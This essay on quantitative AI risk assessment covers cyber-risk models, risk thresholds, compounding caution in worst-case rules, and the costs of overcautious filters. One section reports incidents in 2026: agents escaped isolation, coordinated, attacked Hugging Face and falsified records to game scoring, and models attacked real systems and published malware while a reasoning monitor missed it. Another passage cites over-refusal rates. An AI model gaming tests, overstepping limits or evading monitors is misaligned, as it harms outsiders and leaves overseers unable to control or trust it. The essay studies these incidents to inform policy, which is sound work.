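*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) keeps the basic method but gives up precise probabilities. Assessors work through a structured list of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They then trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Finally, they rate likelihood and severity in broad bands,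 record their assumptions, and use a workbook to combine the ratings into a report card.

The pathways can start with the AI's own behaviour as well as with a malicious user. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm caused by incompetence, when a system fails to do what people want, from harm caused by competence, when it succeeds at something people don't want. They expect the second kind to be larger, and also harder to foresee because ordinary tests are designed to find failures.

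They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Britain planned in detail for the wrong pandemic, which is a good argument for that choice. But broad bands are of little use close to a limit, because a band from 0.003 to 0.03 successful attacks a year would contain both the model that fails at 90% blocking and the one that passes at 95%.

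SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed a more detailed method with six steps, which Murray and colleagues set out:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
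5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies. It measured risk as expected losses per year and used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. For instance, an expert might have to estimate how likely criminals would be to get into a small company's network if their AI could solve a particular task.

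Nine human experts made estimates for a scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios and instructed it to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

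The AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. An AI that could solve all the chosen tasks raised them further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others it came mainly from attacks that were more damaging or more likely to succeed. A company that measures only how well its model hacks would therefore miss part of the danger.

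The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall probably came from how they answered rather than from any effect of AI.

These models also include a worst-case assumption, that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have defeated the safeguards or because they are using an altered open-weight model. The models leave out any new defences too. In the example of the 50 groups, this would be like stopping the calculation at 0.15 successful attacks a year. A developer deciding on a release would still have to estimate how much its safeguards reduce that figure.

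### An estimate for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues estimated that, if anyone could use a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview through a company's servers, cyberattacks would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year, on top of the roughly $500 billion they would cause without AI. They compared the extra harm with a reference level of $1 billion a year. They took that amount from California's law, which applies it to a single incident.

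To keep the harm below the reference level, access controls would have to reduce it to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. Whether vetting customers achieves this depends on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often attackers take over legitimate accounts, how often jailbreaks work, and how well the company protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues had to assume a value for the combined effect because they had no audited measurements.

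Their conclusion about public access is much firmer. The $500 billion baseline could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but public access exceeds the reference level throughout that range. The calculation ignores the help that AI gives defenders, which matters most against common attacks such as phishing. Even if defenders cancelled out all the extra harm from those attacks, about $18 billion a year would remain. The estimate is therefore good enough to rule out unrestricted access, if one accepts the reference level, but too rough to show whether vetted access is safe enough.

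For biology, Anterola and colleagues decided that there was too little evidence to support any figure. Most tests measure whether a model can provide information, and few measure whether it helps with the physical work of growing, stabilising and spreading a biological agent. Because the probabilities of completing each step multiply, an attacker who gets excellent advice may still be very unlikely to succeed if one physical step remains hard.

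### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help set risk limits. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. When new evidence about one variable arrives, the network updates the others. The paper's example is phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim and send more of them, while defenders use AI to detect them.

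In the 50-group example, suppose assessors think there is a 70% chance that the safeguards block 95% of cases and a 30% chance that they block only 80%. The expected added risk is 0.7 × 0.0075 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.01425, which is over the limit. A red team then attacks the safeguards and fails to break them. If the red team had an 80% chance of failing against the stronger safeguards and a 20% chance against the weaker ones, assessors update the probability that the safeguards are strong to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. The expected added risk drops to 0.0097, and the model passes.

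Assessors can see exactly how the red team's result affected the verdict, which they can't do when a committee weighs the evidence as a whole. They can also see how much the verdict depends on how reliable they think the red team is. If the red team had a 40% chance of failing even against weak safeguards, the expected risk would be 0.0115 and the model would still be over the limit.

Large networks are difficult to build because someone has to supply so many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. As Jackson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

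### Working back from a risk limit

A company could use estimates like these to set its rules, rather than rely on them for each release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define how much risk is acceptable, model how AI could cause harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes a capability threshold, and the company then decides mainly by testing whether a model has reached it.

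In the example, the limit is 0.01 added successes among 50 attacks. Without safeguards, this allows the model to raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.12%. With 90% blocking, the chance with the model's full help could reach 0.3%, and with 95% blocking it could reach 0.5%. The developer could therefore require 90% blocking above 0.12% and 95% blocking above 0.3%, and withhold any model above 0.5% until it had better safeguards. Evaluators would still have to work out which test scores correspond to those levels. Companies could naturally include the results in the EU code's risk tiers, which they define by capability.

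This procedure doesn't make the estimates more accurate. If there are really 100 attacks a year, all three thresholds are too high. But the company makes the estimates before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders have time to challenge them. Koessler and colleagues also expect that setting a limit in advance will make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

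The company may respond by producing a lower estimate instead. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that different people assess different stages of an attack. An assessor who sees only the production stage can't easily adjust their estimate to bring the total under the limit.

A shared risk limit would also make companies' thresholds more consistent. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. But Anterola and colleagues point out that only GPT-5.5 triggered a formal cybersecurity threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, though its policy didn't require it to.

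Someone still has to choose the limit, and other industries don't agree on one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities considered an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. If each successful attack in the example killed 1,000 people, the limit of 0.01 would be a hundred times looser than the British limit, and the safeguards would have to block more than 99.9% of cases to meet the British one. Even without AI, the 50 groups would succeed 0.05 times a year, far above any of these limits.

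A limit on the risk that AI adds is therefore more practical than a limit on total risk. Koessler and colleagues want the limit set in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. The limit also needs a fixed baseline, because total risk can rise undetected if the baseline shifts, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns.

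Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. For now, they would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are too unreliable.

### Rare attacks and determined attackers

That unreliability is mainly due to AI's lack of a long accident record. In the example, the chance that none of the 50 groups would succeed in ten years is about 61% if the model did not exist, and 52% if the developer released it with 90% blocking. Ten years without a success would therefore be almost no evidence that the release had been safe. Rasmussen's team had hardly any meltdowns to study either, but it had records of how often pumps and valves failed.

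This objection is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and the yearly figures barely move, reviewers will know something is wrong with the model. The records are far from perfect, because victims often keep attacks quiet and estimates of the damage vary widely. They may also become less useful as more criminals adopt AI, since researchers will have few recent attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline.

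A more fundamental difference from nuclear power is that attackers look for new ways past the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards block 90% of attempts and each group can try ten times, with an independent chance each time. About 65% of the groups would eventually get help, and the added risk would be 0.098 successes a year instead of 0.015. If someone published a jailbreak that worked for everyone, the added risk would return to 0.15. Assessors can allow for this by estimating what share of attackers will eventually get through. They can also assume that all of them will, as SaferAI did, which combines a worst-case assumption about one step with estimated odds for the others.

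That compromise is harder to apply to misalignment. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling a modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An assessor could still calculate the probability that a hostile model would get past the company's monitoring, but the final figure would depend heavily on the probability that the model is hostile.

### Expert disagreement and false precision

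Where there is no record, assessors have to ask experts, whose estimates can differ widely. For the ransomware scenario, human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the individual steps of an attack, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

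The human experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each of the nine followed this pattern, and the correlations ranged from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

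These weaknesses are real, but they were noticed only because the experts gave numbers. Two experts who both say that a model "significantly" helps criminals may never discover that one means twice as much damage and the other twenty times as much. Because SaferAI's experts had to give figures, researchers now know that better evidence about the number of attackers would probably resolve more of the disagreement than another hacking test.

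People may mistake a rough estimate for a measurement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the capability data behind them soon became outdated. The best model in their study solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, while Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% by July 2026. An average can also hide the outcomes that matter most. If 99 attacks cause $1 million of damage each and the hundredth causes $10 billion, the average is about $101 million, which is far from the damage any of the attacks caused. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly and suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

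A regulator can guard against false precision by applying the limit to the top of the range instead of the best estimate. With 95% blocking, the best estimate in the example is 0.0075 successes a year. If it could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, as Rasmussen's team said of its own probabilities, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0375. The model would then fail, because the top of that range is above the limit of 0.01. To pass, the developer would need safeguards that block about 98.7% of cases, or more if its error bounds were too narrow, as Rasmussen's were.

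## Are worst-case rules too cautious?

A regulator who applies a limit to the top of a range, rather than to the best estimate, deliberately overstates the risk. Critics think AI companies and governments already do this too much. They say worst-case rules ignore how likely the harm is, so society can lose large and fairly certain benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. The safeguards also get in the way of biologists and security staff, and if the predicted disaster doesn't happen, people stop believing the warnings.

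### Nightmare scenarios

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as though it were certain. He argued that they consider only what could go wrong, which is half of a cost-benefit analysis, and expect anyone with a proposal to prove that the worst outcome is impossible. Their reasoning can also support either side of a question, because a new nuclear plant might melt down and a country without one might run short of power. Sunstein makes the same objection to precaution. Schneier added that this way of thinking rewards ignorance, since people who know little have more room to imagine dangers.

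Schneier was writing about terrorism and airport security, but his complaint about proof applies well to AI. Anthropic had to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer show that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a developer who took such a standard literally could never meet it.

Schneier also thinks that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it. That principle doesn't help much here, because releasing a powerful model and adding a new restriction on releases are both changes.

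The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar scepticism to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is zero and that research might settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try an AI system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important.

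AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can treat speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category. The asteroid example supports this position. When the chance of impact was put at 2%, it was sensible to keep measuring and start thinking about what to do before anyone knew whether the asteroid would hit. A speculative risk can justify a modest precaution while people look for better evidence, but it is a poor reason for a burdensome and permanent one.

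Narayanan and Kapoor also object to replacing worst cases with probabilities. They argue that forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate the odds, so forecasts about AI are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help however AI develops, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or rewarding people who report software flaws. They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful models, because many users would then depend on a few companies and a single leak could undo the protection.

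Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. But governments need a stronger justification if they restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on companies rather than criminals, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did all three. A company's decision to hold back its own model is much easier to defend.

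Encryption is their best historical example. The US government restricted its export because criminals could use it to hide from the police, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials were right that criminals would use it, but they gave far too little weight to its benefits for everyone else. Encryption differs from a model that could help make a virus, because a criminal who uses it still needs some other means of killing thousands of people.

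Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a restriction delays wide access to a capability by only a few months, and its value depends on how defenders use that time. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of head start.

### How caution compounds

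Critics of environmental regulation identified a different problem in the 1980s. An assessor who makes several cautious assumptions, each reasonable on its own, can end up with an estimate that nobody would defend.

Suppose the risk from a model is the product of four uncertain factors: the number of attackers, the chance that each gets past the safeguards, the chance that the model's help is enough, and the damage from a successful attack. Assume the factors are independent and each has a *lognormal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Assume also that each factor's 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is five times its median. A cautious assessor sets every factor at its 95th percentile.

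When the assessor multiplies the four factors, their logarithms add up. Each logarithm is 1.645 standard deviations above its average, so the sum is 4 × 1.645 = 6.58 of those standard deviations above its own average. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only twice that of a single logarithm. The result is therefore 6.58 ÷ 2 = 3.29 standard deviations above average, which is about the 99.95th percentile. The assessor wanted an estimate with a 1 in 20 chance of being exceeded, but the actual chance is about 1 in 2,000.

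| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Cautious estimate, as a multiple of the median risk | True 95th percentile of the risk, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 99th | 25 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 125 | 16 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 625 | 25 |

With four factors, the cautious estimate is 25 times the true 95th percentile and about 92 times the average risk.

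Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), found this pattern in how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed chemicals that might cause cancer. The agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound" at almost every step. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To find the maximum risk to an individual, it imagined someone who was born at the most polluted spot, never left or went indoors, and died there. If an assessor multiplies five factors and sets each at only twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning chemical, experts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

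Assessors can overstate risks more when they know less about them, which can put the risks in the wrong order. Overstating every risk by the same factor would preserve the order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but an agency overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, so the agency bans B instead of A. People assessing AI risks could make the same mistake when comparing biological weapons with hacking, because there are far fewer records for biological weapons to limit overstatement.

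Nichols and Zeckhauser also show how someone trying to be safe can choose the greater danger. One chemical has a known risk of causing cancer of 1 in 10,000 a year. Another is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Anyone who compares worst cases will choose the first, although the average risk from the second is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

They recommend that scientists report the expected risk and let policymakers decide how much society should pay to reduce it. If the estimates are always too high, policymakers will learn to discount them, and nobody will know by how much. This is good advice for AI companies too. A company can still set a strict limit, but it should add its margin of safety once, openly, after estimating the expected risk.

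The argument has limits. Nichols and Zeckhauser were writing about chemicals that cause scattered cases of cancer, and they said that attitudes to large catastrophes were mostly irrelevant to that problem, but those attitudes are central for AI. The four factors also may not be independent, because a group with good scientists is more likely to succeed at every step. If the factors' logarithms have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the cautious estimate falls at about the 98th percentile instead of the 99.95th.

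Assessors may also be less cautious than they think. If two of the four supposedly cautious figures are medians, the product falls at exactly the 95th percentile, as intended. This is a real possibility for AI, because weak elicitation lowers the estimates while assumptions about rich and skilled attackers raise them. *Who's Exaggerating?*, a Discover Magazine article by the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, also disputes the charge in Congress that risk experts are overcautious.

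### The environmental worst-case rule

For several years, US law required officials to analyse worst cases. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In November 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw this process, issued a rule for studies that lacked important information. An agency had to obtain the information unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it. Without it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If the agency then went ahead, its study had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

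The rule was milder than its reputation, since it didn't forbid any project and required an assessment of likelihood as well as severity. But opponents of pesticide spraying on public land in the Pacific Northwest used it very successfully in court, and the agencies that lost began to lobby against it.

In 1983, the Council proposed requiring agencies to do a worst-case analysis only if the harm passed an initial threshold of probability. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the existing rule as one for rare but important cases in which an agency wants to take an action that may have severe consequences and doesn't know what they will be. Other critics of the proposal warned that a threshold would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. The Council withdrew the proposal and asked the public about the rule itself.

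Most of the 161 responses reported problems with worst-case analysis. Many people pointed out that adding another variable can always make a worst case worse. Paul Slovic, an expert on how people perceive risk, wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

The Council withdrew the requirement in April 1986. It wrote in its final rule (Federal Register, 1986) that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". An agency that lacked information now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible evidence supported the analysis.

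The dispute reached the Supreme Court through a plan for a ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service was unsure how the resort would affect a herd of mule deer, and an appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis even though the Council had already dropped the rule. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that the Act itself had never required worst-case analysis, that the old rule may well have been a permissible way to apply the Act, and that the Council had good reason to change it. The Act prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not unwise ones, so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

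The ruling came on 1 May. On 24 March, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska, far more than the clean-up crews could handle. A law journal article, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, called the timing ironic. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the replacement rule too, along with all its other regulations under the Act.

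This history is useful to critics of worst-case rules for AI, but it doesn't support dropping the worst case altogether. The Council objected to speculation without evidence but kept the duty to study unlikely catastrophes. Evaluators can gather evidence about misuse by testing whether a model can exploit software or solve virology problems, a method that forest officials lacked. Slovic's complaint is harder to answer when the risk is misalignment, because one can always imagine a more cunning model.

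### Who pays for the safeguards?

AI safeguards mostly burden honest users. Because attackers are rare, even a fairly accurate filter turns away many honest people for each dangerous one. If one biology request in a million came from someone building a weapon, a filter that refused 4.7% of harmless requests, as Astra did in SecureBio's tests, would block about 47,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it received.

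Such a filter could still be worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that each wrong refusal wastes a dollar's worth of a biologist's time, and that each dangerous request, if answered, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Blocking one dangerous request then prevents $100,000 of damage on average and costs $47,000 in wrong refusals. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, blocking it prevents only $10,000 of damage on average, and the filter does more harm than good. A developer who refuses to estimate the likelihood can't tell these cases apart, which is the best reason to think that a pure worst-case rule will sometimes be too strict.

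Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, so the average user hardly notices them. But those sessions presumably belonged mostly to people who work in biology, chemistry or security, and some of them must have found the model almost useless for their jobs. An average over all users is a poor guide to the experience of either a virologist or an attacker.

Security staff have particular reason to complain, because Astra's standard safeguards blocked nearly all harmless demonstrations of exploits. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders solves most of this problem for the people it admits. It helps less if a small hospital has never heard of the programme, or if a company applies in the middle of an attack.

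Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. It turned to Chinese models instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Platformer blames the Trump administration, which it says made limits on hacking ability a condition of releasing the American models.

The refusal rate also measures only part of the harm that filters do. It counts a refusal that sends a biologist to a textbook for ten minutes the same as one that ends a project, and it leaves out everyone who stopped asking. A developer that wants to know whether its filters are too strict should interview the people they stop.

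### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test in which OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

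The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could pass impossible tasks. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the task. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got their answers. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

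The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced its drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, involving four models and seven test runs. The testers told each model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 real systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they believed they were in a simulation. After investigating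 further, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they weren't in one and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

To check this, Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added hints that it wasn't allowed to, the model attacked much less often.

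Other organisations had similar trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta also admitted its AI systems had gone rogue.

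### Should a developer assume misalignment?

Narayanan and Kapoor expected bad behaviour to show up before anyone gave a system consequential work. In one sense it did, since it appeared in tests and the companies responded. But the tests did real damage to outsiders, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution.

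The incidents also show that an average can mislead when a model often behaves harmfully in a situation that rarely arises. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these seven runs, or one in 69 million. Yet when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Newer models did the same about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

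A developer that had treated its models as possibly hostile would have made sure the test machines were isolated and watched them closely, without needing a theory of the models' goals. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. This strongly supports assuming misalignment when designing a test environment, where the precaution takes fairly little effort and money and doesn't inconvenience customers.

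This evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that the models have hostile aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and tamper with records, which is more worrying, but apparently they did it to pass a test. A system that will break into a company for a better score is dangerous, but it is different from one that behaves well for years while waiting for a chance to seize power.

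No one can calculate from these cases how often a model will misbehave in an ordinary office, either. The testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and told the models to hack, and each of Anthropic's runs lasted at least ten hours. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, and found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But office workers also set impossible tasks and forget to say what is off limits. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

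Worst-case testing can also create risks. The evaluators removed the safeguards to see what the models could do at worst, and with a faulty set-up they created the danger they were trying to measure.

### The opposite complaint

Some critics think company policies are far from cautious enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed policies that five companies had published by March 2025. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but not on behalf of the whole institute. They believe disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding.

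Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones it can't yet detect. They found that most policies tried to avoid known dangers, some made progress on detecting new ones, and almost none allowed for dangers not yet detected. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance is not evidence of safety. They would accept an argument that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion is below some stated figure.

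They want companies to estimate the chance that they have failed to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that their tests have missed one, and the risk that remains after all safeguards. None of the five policies included a method for producing such numbers. Companies have since revised their policies, and Anthropic now publishes risk ratings, but in words rather than numbers.

Collman and colleagues, surprisingly, share Schneier's objection to decisions made without regard to likelihood. Schneier suspects that an honest estimate would often be reassuring, while they suspect that it would be so alarming that companies avoid making one. Both views are suspicions rather than estimates, and a figure for dangers that nobody has thought of would also be mostly guesswork, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. But a company that published one would at least have to defend it.

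The 2026 incidents support the minefield argument better than they support the prediction of disaster. Anthropic had a long list of tests, but the trouble came from a combination that wasn't on it. Collman and colleagues warn that a defender who covers 99% of possible attack routes may still lose almost every time if the attacker is good at finding the remaining 1%. Adding a test for each new incident won't solve that problem, but isolation and monitoring can help even with failures nobody foresaw.

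The same rules can be too cautious in one place and too lax in another, as Nichols and Zeckhauser found with chemicals. Limits on American models kept Hugging Face from using the best tools to defend itself, while OpenAI was reportedly not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Even rough estimates of both dangers might have led someone to loosen the limits and strengthen the monitoring.

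## Should capability alone trigger safeguards?

The defenders at Hugging Face and the agents that attacked it needed much the same skills, so a rule based only on capability treats them alike. Critics of capability thresholds object that harm also depends on who the attackers are, what other barriers they face, what defenders gain from the same model, how the developer deploys it, and what the model tends to do. A threshold that ignores these factors may require heavy safeguards for a model that nobody could do much harm with, and fail to cover a weaker model in a dangerous setting.

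### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that with a few exceptions nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the website, which the model isn't given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a model that never wrote anything false to summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context later.

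They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are examples. They would still test models, but mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

They are right about phishing. They apply the same argument to biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, and a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Fable 5's broad filters came close to doing this, but Anthropic planned to give selected biologists fuller access. The model has no information about what a customer will do in the laboratory, but the developer can check who the customer is, which supplies some of the missing context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to the essay, sensibly argues that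 some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

A trigger based on context would also be hard to write. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means the road layout, speed limits and weather. Nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer can at least test capability before release. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing against treating capability as the verdict than against using it to trigger safeguards.

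Capability thresholds also don't account for how many people want to cause harm, though a model's capability partly determines how many of those people can act. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some attack and only 10 have the skill. If a model gives the skill to one in ten of the rest, the number of capable attackers rises from 10 to 109. If 900 already had the skill, the same model would add only 10. A company can't count these people, but it can ask whether a lack of skill holds them back, and set its thresholds for the skills that are scarce.

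### Novices in the laboratory

Attackers also face obstacles that a model may not remove. Researchers can study these by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, and comparing how far they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instruction. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants were given five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

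Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a pooled analysis, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

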